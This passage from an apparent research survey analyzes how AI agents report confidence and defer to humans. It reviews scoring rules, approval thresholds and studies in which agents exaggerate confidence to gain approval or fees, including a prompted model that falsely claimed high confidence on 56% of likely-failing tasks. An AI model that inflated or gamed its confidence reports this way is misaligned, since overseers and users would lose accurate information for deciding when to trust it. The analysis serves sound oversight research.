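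| Fast model | AUROC of its confidence | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over random deferral (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | +15 |
| Laya-v3, trained on Doom | 0.87 | 59% | 72% | +11 |
| doomGemma, trained on Doom | 0.86 | 86% | 84% | +3 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | +5 |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 |

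Models whose confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones gained the most from deferring. Across nine models without training on the game, each tested with two orderings of the answer options, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain over random deferral was 0.87. The 18 results aren't independent, since each model appears twice. Accuracy alone was a poor guide, because Kev 9B and Strands Decider were among the most accurate of the nine and gained nothing. doomGemma chose better than chance which decisions to pass on, but deferring still lowered its accuracy because the reasoner was weaker than doomGemma.

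The base Laya model's confidence was high in fights, where it was right 98% of the time, and low at exits, where it was always wrong. Within a single type of situation, its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 (chance is 0.5). Recognizing the type of situation was enough to decide when to defer here because the model's accuracy varied so much between types.

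The 75% figure is somewhat optimistic because Bailo chose the best model and the deferral rate on the same questions used to measure accuracy. When Bailo made those choices on half of the games and tested them on the other half, the gain over random deferral was 13 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 18. The gain over the better party alone was only 5 points, with an interval from −12 to 11. With the answer options in random order, the gain over random deferral fell to 8 points, and the combination was about 5 points less accurate than the reasoner alone, though that difference could be noise. The evidence therefore supports using deferral to get roughly the reasoner's accuracy with far fewer calls, but it doesn't establish that the combination is more accurate than the reasoner alone.

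### When does cutting off the least confident cases help?

Many systems hand over every case below a confidence cut-off. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* gives the exact condition under which raising the cut-off never lowers accuracy on the cases the system keeps. There must be no *inversion zone*, meaning a band of confidence in which the system is more accurate than it is on all the cases above that band. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks it rates between 70% and 90%, but on only 80% of an equal number it rates higher. Raising the cut-off from 70% to 90% then lowers its success rate on the tasks it keeps from 85% to 80%.

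In the paper's experiments, whether the condition held depended on the source of the uncertainty. One experiment used film ratings and measured confidence by the number of past ratings available. For new users, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the least confident 25% of predictions were dropped. When the task was to predict later ratings from earlier ones, the error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 after dropping 10%, then rose to 1.035 after dropping 25%. A long history of ratings did little to identify users whose tastes had changed.

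Updating the cut-offs with recent data didn't solve this, because the confidence signal still ranked the cases in the wrong order. Disagreement among five copies of the model with different random starts was a much better signal, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with one small reversal. Ronald Doku, the paper's author, acknowledges that the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one dataset and that all the tests used past data. A coding agent could face a similar problem if it bases its confidence on how often it has used a software library and the library then changes.

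The condition concerns only the cases the system keeps. To check that deferral helps overall, an evaluator has to compare both parties in each confidence band. Handing over a band is worthwhile only if the other party's success rate there, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the agent's. Agent B has no inversion zone, but handing over its low-confidence tasks still makes the combined result worse.

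### Deferral as a stopping problem

During a long task, the agent can defer now or continue and perhaps defer later. Waiting can bring information, but the next step may also do damage that the other party can't undo. The agent should hand over when the value of doing so now is higher than the average value of its best choice after one more step:

value now = the larger of (q_t − c_t) and (average value after the next step).

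Here q_t is the other party's chance of success from the current state, and c_t is the cost of asking at that point.

Suppose a coding agent has a 60% chance of completing a database migration and an engineer has an 80% chance, but asking the engineer lowers the expected value by 0.05. Deferring at once is then worth 0.75, and continuing alone is worth 0.60. The agent could also run a test on a copy of the database first. As in the earlier bug-fixing example, a pass (probability 0.6) would raise its chance to 90% and a failure would lower it to 15%. If it continues after a pass and defers after a failure, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.84, so it should run the test before deciding.

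Now suppose the only way to learn the same thing is to start the migration on the live database. If it goes wrong, the engineer can rescue it only 30% of the time, so asking for help at that point is worth 0.25, after subtracting 0.05 for asking. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64, and the agent should defer before starting the migration. The agent's confidence is 60% in both cases, so a confidence threshold would lead to the same decision in both.

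Lin and colleagues argue that agents' mistakes often come early, with high confidence, and can't be undone, so a confidence score at the end comes too late. They also propose judging an intervention by how much it would change the outcome. If an agent has a 10% chance of success and an engineer taking over would have the same 10%, the run will probably fail, but there is no reason to hand it over. An evaluator could estimate both chances by restoring the same intermediate state several times and letting the agent and the engineer each continue from it.

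When the environment keeps changing, the other decision maker's chance of success also depends on how long it takes to respond. Bailo tested this by letting Doom continue in real time while the reasoner was thinking. In the settings where the fast model followed the reasoner's plans for longer, a typical plan began 9 to 29 seconds after the picture it was based on. The player didn't reach the exit in any of the 33 games. With one of the fast models, the player covered just as much of the map when a fixed instruction to explore replaced the reasoner, but died 2.7 times per game instead of 1.3. With only three games per setting, the difference in deaths could be noise.

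## Does the report stay honest when it decides who acts?

A proper score makes honest reporting the agent's best strategy only if the agent gains nothing from its report besides the score. In practice, reports often have other effects. For example, a company might use an *approval rule* that lets a coding agent merge its own changes whenever it reports at least 80% confidence and sends all other tasks to an engineer. If training has also rewarded the agent for finishing tasks on its own, the agent has a reason to report 80% when its actual confidence is 75%.

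### Experts with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies the same conflict in human experts. In one example, a mayor plans a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall. Suppose the mayor rents it when the forecast is 40% or more, the forecaster believes the chance is 35%, and the kickback is worth 0.01 on the scale of the Brier loss. Reporting 40% raises the forecaster's expected loss by (0.40 − 0.35)² = 0.0025, which is less than the kickback, so the forecaster does better by lying.

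Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*. The mayor pays the forecaster a proper score, plus 0.01 whenever the ceremony takes place in the park. The forecaster then gets the same extra 0.01 whatever the mayor decides, so honest reporting is best again. This works only if the mayor knows what the kickback is worth. If she pays only 0.006, the hall is still worth 0.004 more to the forecaster, who will report 40% whenever the true belief is between about 34% and 40%. Boutilier derives bounds on how far an expert will misreport when the decision maker knows the expert's interests only roughly. The bounds are tighter if the total score penalizes errors more heavily near the forecast at which the decision changes.

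### Outcomes seen only for the chosen option

The mayor learns whether it rained no matter where the ceremony takes place. But a user who asks an agent about two patches and applies only one never learns whether the other would have worked. The agent can then have a reason to lie even if it doesn't care which patch the user applies.

Suppose patch A has a 60% chance of fixing a bug and patch B has a 5% chance. The user applies the patch with the higher report, and the agent receives the Brier loss for that patch alone. If the agent is honest, the user applies A and the expected loss is 0.24. If it reports 0% for A and 5% for B, the user applies B and the expected loss is 0.0475. The agent improves its score by steering the user to a patch with a 95% chance of failing, and because the user never applies A, the false report about A is never checked against an outcome.

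Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, credit Othman and Sandholm with noticing this problem in 2010. They show that it also affects markets in which experts take turns correcting a shared forecast and each earn the amount by which they improve its score. In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the final forecast gives the better chance of profit. The current forecast is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

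Chen and colleagues prove that, with rare exceptions, getting honest reports about every option requires giving every option some chance of being chosen. The decision maker then divides the chosen option's score by its chance of being chosen. In the patch example, the user could apply the patch with the higher report 90% of the time and the other patch 10% of the time, dividing the loss by 0.9 or 0.1. The division cancels the chance of applying each patch, so the agent's expected loss is the sum of the full Brier losses for both patches, whichever one it favors. That expected loss is now 0.29 for honest reports and 0.65 for the lie. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) derives the same scores from a more general theorem. In its formula, an option with no chance of being chosen adds nothing to the incentive for accuracy.

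The drawback is that the user sometimes has to apply a patch that everyone expects to fail. In the example, this lowers the chance of fixing the bug from 60% to 54.5%. Applying the worse patch only 1% of the time would nearly remove this drawback, but its loss would then count 100 times whenever the user did apply it, which makes the scores very noisy. Chen and colleagues add that a decision maker's threat to take a bad action may not be credible. For software, it is often better to run both patches on copies of the files and score both reports normally.

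Chen and colleagues also suggest asking a single expert for a recommendation and paying according to how it turns out, for example with a share of the profit. The decision maker can then follow the advice every time. The training reward of Damani and colleagues, correctness minus the Brier loss, works this way. An agent that honestly reports its chance of success p expects a reward of p². That is 0.36 for patch A and 0.0025 for patch B, so the agent does best by recommending A and reporting 60%. The same reward could cover deferral if the agent also received it for the engineer's results. An agent with an 80% chance of success would expect 0.64 from acting and 0.90 from handing the task to an engineer with a 95% chance. This works only if the agent has no separate reason to prefer acting itself.

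### Setting the bar above the break-even point

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyzes an agent that does have such a reason. It receives a proper score for its report and also gains a fixed amount from approval. Suppose that letting the agent act is worthwhile when p is at least 0.8, for instance because an engineer would succeed 82% of the time and asking the engineer carries a penalty of 0.02. Suppose also that the agent would accept an expected Brier loss up to 0.01 higher in return for approval. Reporting r instead of p raises the expected loss by (r − p)², so the agent will exaggerate by up to √0.01 = 0.1 to reach an approval threshold.

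With a bar at 0.8, the agent therefore reports 80% on every task where its chance is between 70% and 80%, and the company approves tasks that it should have given to the engineer. With a bar at 0.9, only tasks with a chance of at least 80% are worth exaggerating about:

| True chance of success | Bar at 0.8: report | Bar at 0.8: decision | Bar at 0.9: report | Bar at 0.9: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
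| 65% | 65% | Engineer | 65% | Engineer |
| 75% | 80% | Agent (wrong) | 75% | Engineer |
| 85% | 85% | Agent | 90% | Agent |
| 95% | 95% | Agent | 95% | Agent |

If the agent's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the wrong approvals under the lower bar cancel a quarter of what the company gains by letting the agent act. The higher bar leads to the right decision on every task, but the agent misreports its chances whenever they are between 80% and 90%.

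Lovén and Tarkoma call the higher bar the *reserve*. It is the report at which exaggerating from the break-even probability adds an expected loss equal to the value of approval. For the Brier loss, this is 0.8 + √0.01 = 0.9. The same definition works for every strictly proper score. Under the log loss, with approval worth 0.01 in units of that loss, the reserve is about 0.85. The reserve doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks, so a company can keep the same bar when that mix changes.

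The reports become less useful because the agent reports every chance of success between 80% and 90% as exactly 90%, and no later correction can recover the true values. If the chances are spread evenly, the agent succeeds on 85% of these tasks. The distortion is harmless if the company uses the report only to decide on approval, but it matters if someone else relies on the number, as when a doctor reads a triage score or an insurer sets a premium from it.

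A company could keep the reports informative by making the chance of approval rise in a straight line with the report. If a report of 60% meant a 60% chance of approval, the agent would add half a percentage point to every report, and anyone could subtract it. But the company would approve 30% of the tasks with about a 30% chance of success. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule is best for the company as long as a working reserve exists. An approval rule that separates good tasks from bad ones always gives the agent a reason to misreport.

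The probability of approval can rise over a range of reports instead of jumping at a single point, but it has to rise steeply. In the example, a rule that raises it in a straight line from 0 at a report of 85% to 1 at 90% sorts the tasks as well as a sharp bar does. If the rise starts at 80% instead, an agent with a 78% chance reports 83% and gets approval 30% of the time, while one with an 82% chance reports 87% and gets it only 70% of the time. A slope that is slightly too gentle does little damage, because the company's loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

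### What the higher bar assumes

The company has to know what approval is worth to the agent relative to accuracy. If the agent in the example is indifferent to approval and reports honestly, a bar at 0.9 wrongly rejects every task with a success chance between 80% and 90%, and the company loses as much as it did with the exaggerating agent and a bar at 0.8. If approval is worth 0.02 instead of 0.01, the bar at 0.9 lets through tasks with only a 76% chance of success. The company could try to estimate the value of approval by rerunning tasks on which the agent's report exactly matched the bar. If the bar is at 0.8 and the lowest true success rate among these tasks is about 70%, approval is worth about (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01.

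Raising the bar only until tasks reported at the bar succeed 80% of the time would be a mistake. If the chances of success are evenly spread, this happens at a bar of 85%, where the agent reports 85% for every task with a chance between 75% and 85%. These chances average 80%, but the half of the tasks with chances below 80% should have gone to the engineer.

The bar also fails if approval is worth too much. At the break-even point of 80%, reporting 100% instead adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected Brier loss, so if approval is worth more than 0.04, some tasks below break-even will clear even a bar of 100%. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the company can still reject every bad task by approving reports of 100% only some of the time. If approval is worth 0.09, it would have to approve 44% of them, and the engineer would also get the rest of the good tasks. Giving accuracy more weight in training is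 less wasteful. With the log loss, some bar below 100% always works because the penalty for a failure at 100% is infinite, but capping that penalty would again limit how much approval can be worth.

The company must also announce its rule in advance and keep to it. When the bar is 0.9, a report of 85% is still above the break-even point, so a company that believed the report would want to approve the task. If the agent expected this, it would report 85% on tasks with a 75% chance of success, and the higher bar would no longer work.

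The analysis also assumes that the evaluator scores every report, including those that lead to rejection. If rejected reports receive no loss because nobody sees what the agent would have done, only acting exposes the agent to an expected loss, which is p(1 − p). That loss is more than approval is worth unless p is above about 99%, so the agent's best strategy is to avoid nearly all work by reporting low confidence. If the evaluator instead gives a reward of 1 − (r − y)², again only for approved tasks, the agent gains by reporting enough confidence to be approved for every task, however unlikely it is to succeed. The two versions of the Brier rule normally give the same incentives, but they differ here because the report determines whether the evaluator applies the rule.

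Running rejected tasks on a copy of the files would supply the missing outcomes. Where that isn't possible, the company could use the method of Chen and colleagues, approving 5% of rejected tasks at random and counting their losses 20 times. Approval would then raise the agent's chance of acting from 5% to 100%, which is worth 0.0095. The bar would move only slightly, to about 0.897. Random approval is unsuitable for tasks where a failure could delete a live database.

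Finally, the agent in the model knows its true chance of success. A higher bar corrects for deliberate exaggeration but not for honest mistakes. Raising it by ten points would not offset overconfidence as large as Kaddour and colleagues found in GPT-5.2-Codex.

A company with more control over the agent's rewards could also get honest reports. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in their setting, every scheme that makes honesty the agent's best strategy amounts to a proper score minus a charge for approval, equal to what approval is worth. This is Boutilier's compensation in another form. Where a reserve exists, the charge makes the reports honest but doesn't improve the decisions. A company that rents a finished model usually can't change the agent's reward, so it can't add the charge.

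### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict as one among three goals, of which an agent can fully reach only two. *Helpfulness* means choosing the most valuable action for every task. *Calibration* here means that each report equals the true probability of success for that task. *Autonomy* means always getting approval. The main premises are that the agent knows its chance of success and the company doesn't, that approval depends on whether the report clears a threshold, and that for some tasks the most valuable action's chance of success is below that threshold.

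An agent might plan a database migration that has a 70% chance of success when approval requires a reported confidence of at least 80%. If it reports 70%, it doesn't get approval and loses autonomy. If it reports 80%, it can go ahead, but its report is miscalibrated. It can also replace the migration with a smaller change that it is 95% sure of, which is less helpful.

The proof takes only a few lines, because a bar is meant to stop an honest agent from acting on such tasks. A company that chose its bar carefully doesn't want full autonomy, so it loses nothing when an honest agent falls short of that. The more useful result is that, under the Brier loss and a sharp bar, an agent that sticks to the most valuable action will give up honest reporting and exaggerate its confidence whenever approval is worth more than the squared distance between its true chance and the bar.

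The result depends on the strict definition of calibration. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have a 75% chance. If it reports 85% on all of them, its reports match its overall success rate and exceed an 80% threshold, and the agent can choose the most valuable action each time. It reaches all three goals under the usual definition of calibration, but only because its reports no longer help the company tell the tasks apart. Lovén and colleagues point out that standard audits, such as those based on expected calibration error, could miss this.

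In their model, the value of approval also depends on the reward for the task, so a single bar may not be enough. If the break-even point is 0.8 and approval is worth 0.01 on large tasks and 0.0025 on small ones, the right bars are 0.9 and 0.85. A bar of 0.9 for both would reject small tasks with a chance of success between 80% and 85%, because approval isn't worth enough for the agent to exaggerate its report up to 0.9.

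An agent can end up exaggerating without reasoning about approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that gradual training under the Brier loss doesn't settle on honest reports if approval carries any reward. Their proof covers a class of simple policies that choose reports at random around a central value. They also argue that the Brier loss is the safest choice, because under other scores any smooth approval rule would fall short of perfect sorting by at least some minimum amount. Lovén and Tarkoma's analysis rules out such a minimum, since smooth rules can come as close to perfect sorting as the company likes under any of the scores they cover. The Brier loss still has a smaller advantage, since it often works with a gentler slope.

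To test the theory, Lovén and colleagues ran an experiment with 540 configurations using *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes several responses and the one with the highest reward is kept. The results supported all five of their hypotheses, with effects between 1.10 and 5.35 standard deviations, and were similar in two other families of open models. Exaggeration also leveled off, as the theory predicts. The largest figures come from an estimation method that inflates effect sizes, as the researchers acknowledge. Best-of-N selection chooses among responses that a model already produces, so the experiment shows which responses such a reward favors but doesn't measure how much weight today's models give to approval.

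#### Two ways to restore honesty

Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which keep helpfulness and calibration but give up some autonomy. In the first, *commitment*, the developer fixes in advance which actions the agent may take. The agent must hand over all other actions, as well as any permitted action whose chance of success is below the bar. This assumes that whoever takes over can do the task well and that something forces the agent to report honestly. The second assumption is demanding because exaggeration is hard to detect. Telling an 85% success rate from a reported 90% takes about 250 tasks, and halving the gap raises this to about 950. A simpler version would grant permission by type of task, using past success rates and ignoring the report. The report could then be honest, but it would no longer help decide which tasks within a type the agent should do.

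The other solution is *role separation*. One model does the work, and a second model, the critic, reports the chance of success. Developers train the critic only on the accuracy of its reports, so it gains nothing from approval. The critic needs the same information as the agent. Small errors also affect approval more than they affect the critic's score. If its reports are typically off by five percentage points, its expected Brier loss rises by only 0.0025, but it may put many tasks within about five points of the bar on the wrong side. Developers would also have to avoid rewarding the critic for how many tasks the whole system completes, since that would give it the agent's incentive to get tasks approved.

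### When only reputation restrains the agent

Many users can't score an agent's reports and can only stop using the agent. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this situation. For each task, a user either does the work herself, which always succeeds, or pays an agent a fee, which the agent keeps even if it fails. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. Some agents are always honest, while others are strategic and care only about their fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how able it is, and she sees the agent's result only if she delegates.

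Suppose success is worth $100 to the user, her own effort costs $40 and the fee is $10. Delegating is then worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. If the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, she would like to delegate only the easy ones.

Arghal and colleagues prove that a two-round game has no equilibrium in which strategic agents report honestly. If the user believed that all agents were honest, she would treat a failure after a high-confidence report as bad luck on an easy task, so a strategic agent could claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Agents that care mostly about the current fee always exaggerate. An agent can also protect its reputation by reporting low confidence, since the user then does the work herself and sees no failure. But reporting low confidence on an easy task can be part of an equilibrium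 only if she believes that honest agents are a minority.

Delegation can still be worthwhile when some reports are dishonest. In the example, a high report justifies delegating if it is at least twice as likely to come from an easy task as from a strategic agent with a hard one. If half of all tasks are easy, this holds as long as at most half of agents are strategic. The user then delegates on every high report, even though some are false.

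#### The experiment with a language model

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. An honest agent would have claimed high confidence on none of the tasks it would probably fail, but the model did so on 56% of them. Ignorance of its abilities can't explain this. On real tasks, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentive made its reports less calibrated and less informative.

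The model sometimes didn't exaggerate where the theory predicts that an agent always should. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate and how secure its own reputation was. They calculate that reporting this way would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. Information missing from the reports accounts for 71% of that loss, so even a user who understood the agent's behavior exactly could recover only the rest, about 20% of the original gains. If all the agents are strategic in this way, a user should delegate only if at least 64% of them are highly able.

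#### What a prompted payoff shows

The experiment shows that a model can distort its reports for gain and will do so in a role where it earns fees. It is weaker evidence of how often deployed agents do this. The game rewards exaggeration, so a model that plays it well may be following its instructions, as it would if it bluffed when asked to play poker. The result applies most directly to an operator who charges per task and tells its agent to maximize revenue. An agent without such instructions would have to acquire the motive in training. Arghal and colleagues consider this plausible because other research has found that training on human feedback can produce flattery and manipulation, but their 56% figure doesn't measure whether training produces this motive.

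Models are overconfident even in tests where nothing depends on their reports, so overconfidence in deployed agents doesn't show that they inflate their reports to get approval. A better test would give an agent the same tasks under different approval bars, without mentioning any payoff. An honest agent's reports would stay the same. If many reports of 80% to 89% rose to 90% when the bar moved from 80% to 90%, the agent would be responding to the bar. Models favor round numbers, so a cluster of reports at a single bar of 90% would be weak evidence. Comparing unusual bars, such as 83% and 87%, would avoid this problem.

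### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Even an agent with no interest in approval can have a reason to misreport if its report changes the chance of success. For example, engineers might give more help to a task that looks promising. If the chance of success is φ(r) = 0.6 + 0.25r, where r is the agent's report, then only a report of 80% matches the chance it produces.

The Brier loss doesn't favor that report. Its expected value is

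(r − φ(r))² + φ(r)(1 − φ(r)),

and the report now affects both terms. The second term falls as success becomes more certain, so the agent gains by exaggerating to attract more help. Its best report is 95%, which raises the chance of success to only 83.75%. The expected loss is 0.149, compared with 0.160 for reporting 80%.

In their 2023 paper *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is a general problem, but that for two outcomes a suitable choice of rule can make it as small as desired if the influence of the report is limited. The expected-score curve G explains how. At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, the gap between the report and the resulting chance of success is

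r − φ(r) = φ′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r),

where φ′(r) measures how strongly the report influences the outcome. The gap is small if the curve's slope G′ is small compared with its curvature G″. For the Brier rule, the ratio G′/G″ is r − ½, so the distortion is worst for reports near 0 or 1. For the curve G(r) = e^(10r), the ratio is always one tenth. The agent's best report in the example is then 83.3%, and the chance of success is 80.8%, a gap of 2.5 points instead of 11.25.

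This rule penalizes a small error at a 10% chance of success about 3,000 times less than the same error at 90%, so it gives an agent almost no reason to be accurate about tasks that will probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no rule achieves the same result in general with more than two outcomes, such as when an agent predicts whether its patch will pass all, some or none of the tests.

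Instead of changing the score, the evaluator could remove the report's influence on the task by hiding a random sample of reports until the tasks are finished and scoring only those. The agent then scores best by honestly reporting its chance of success when nobody sees the report. That figure may be too low or too high for tasks where engineers see the report and respond to it.
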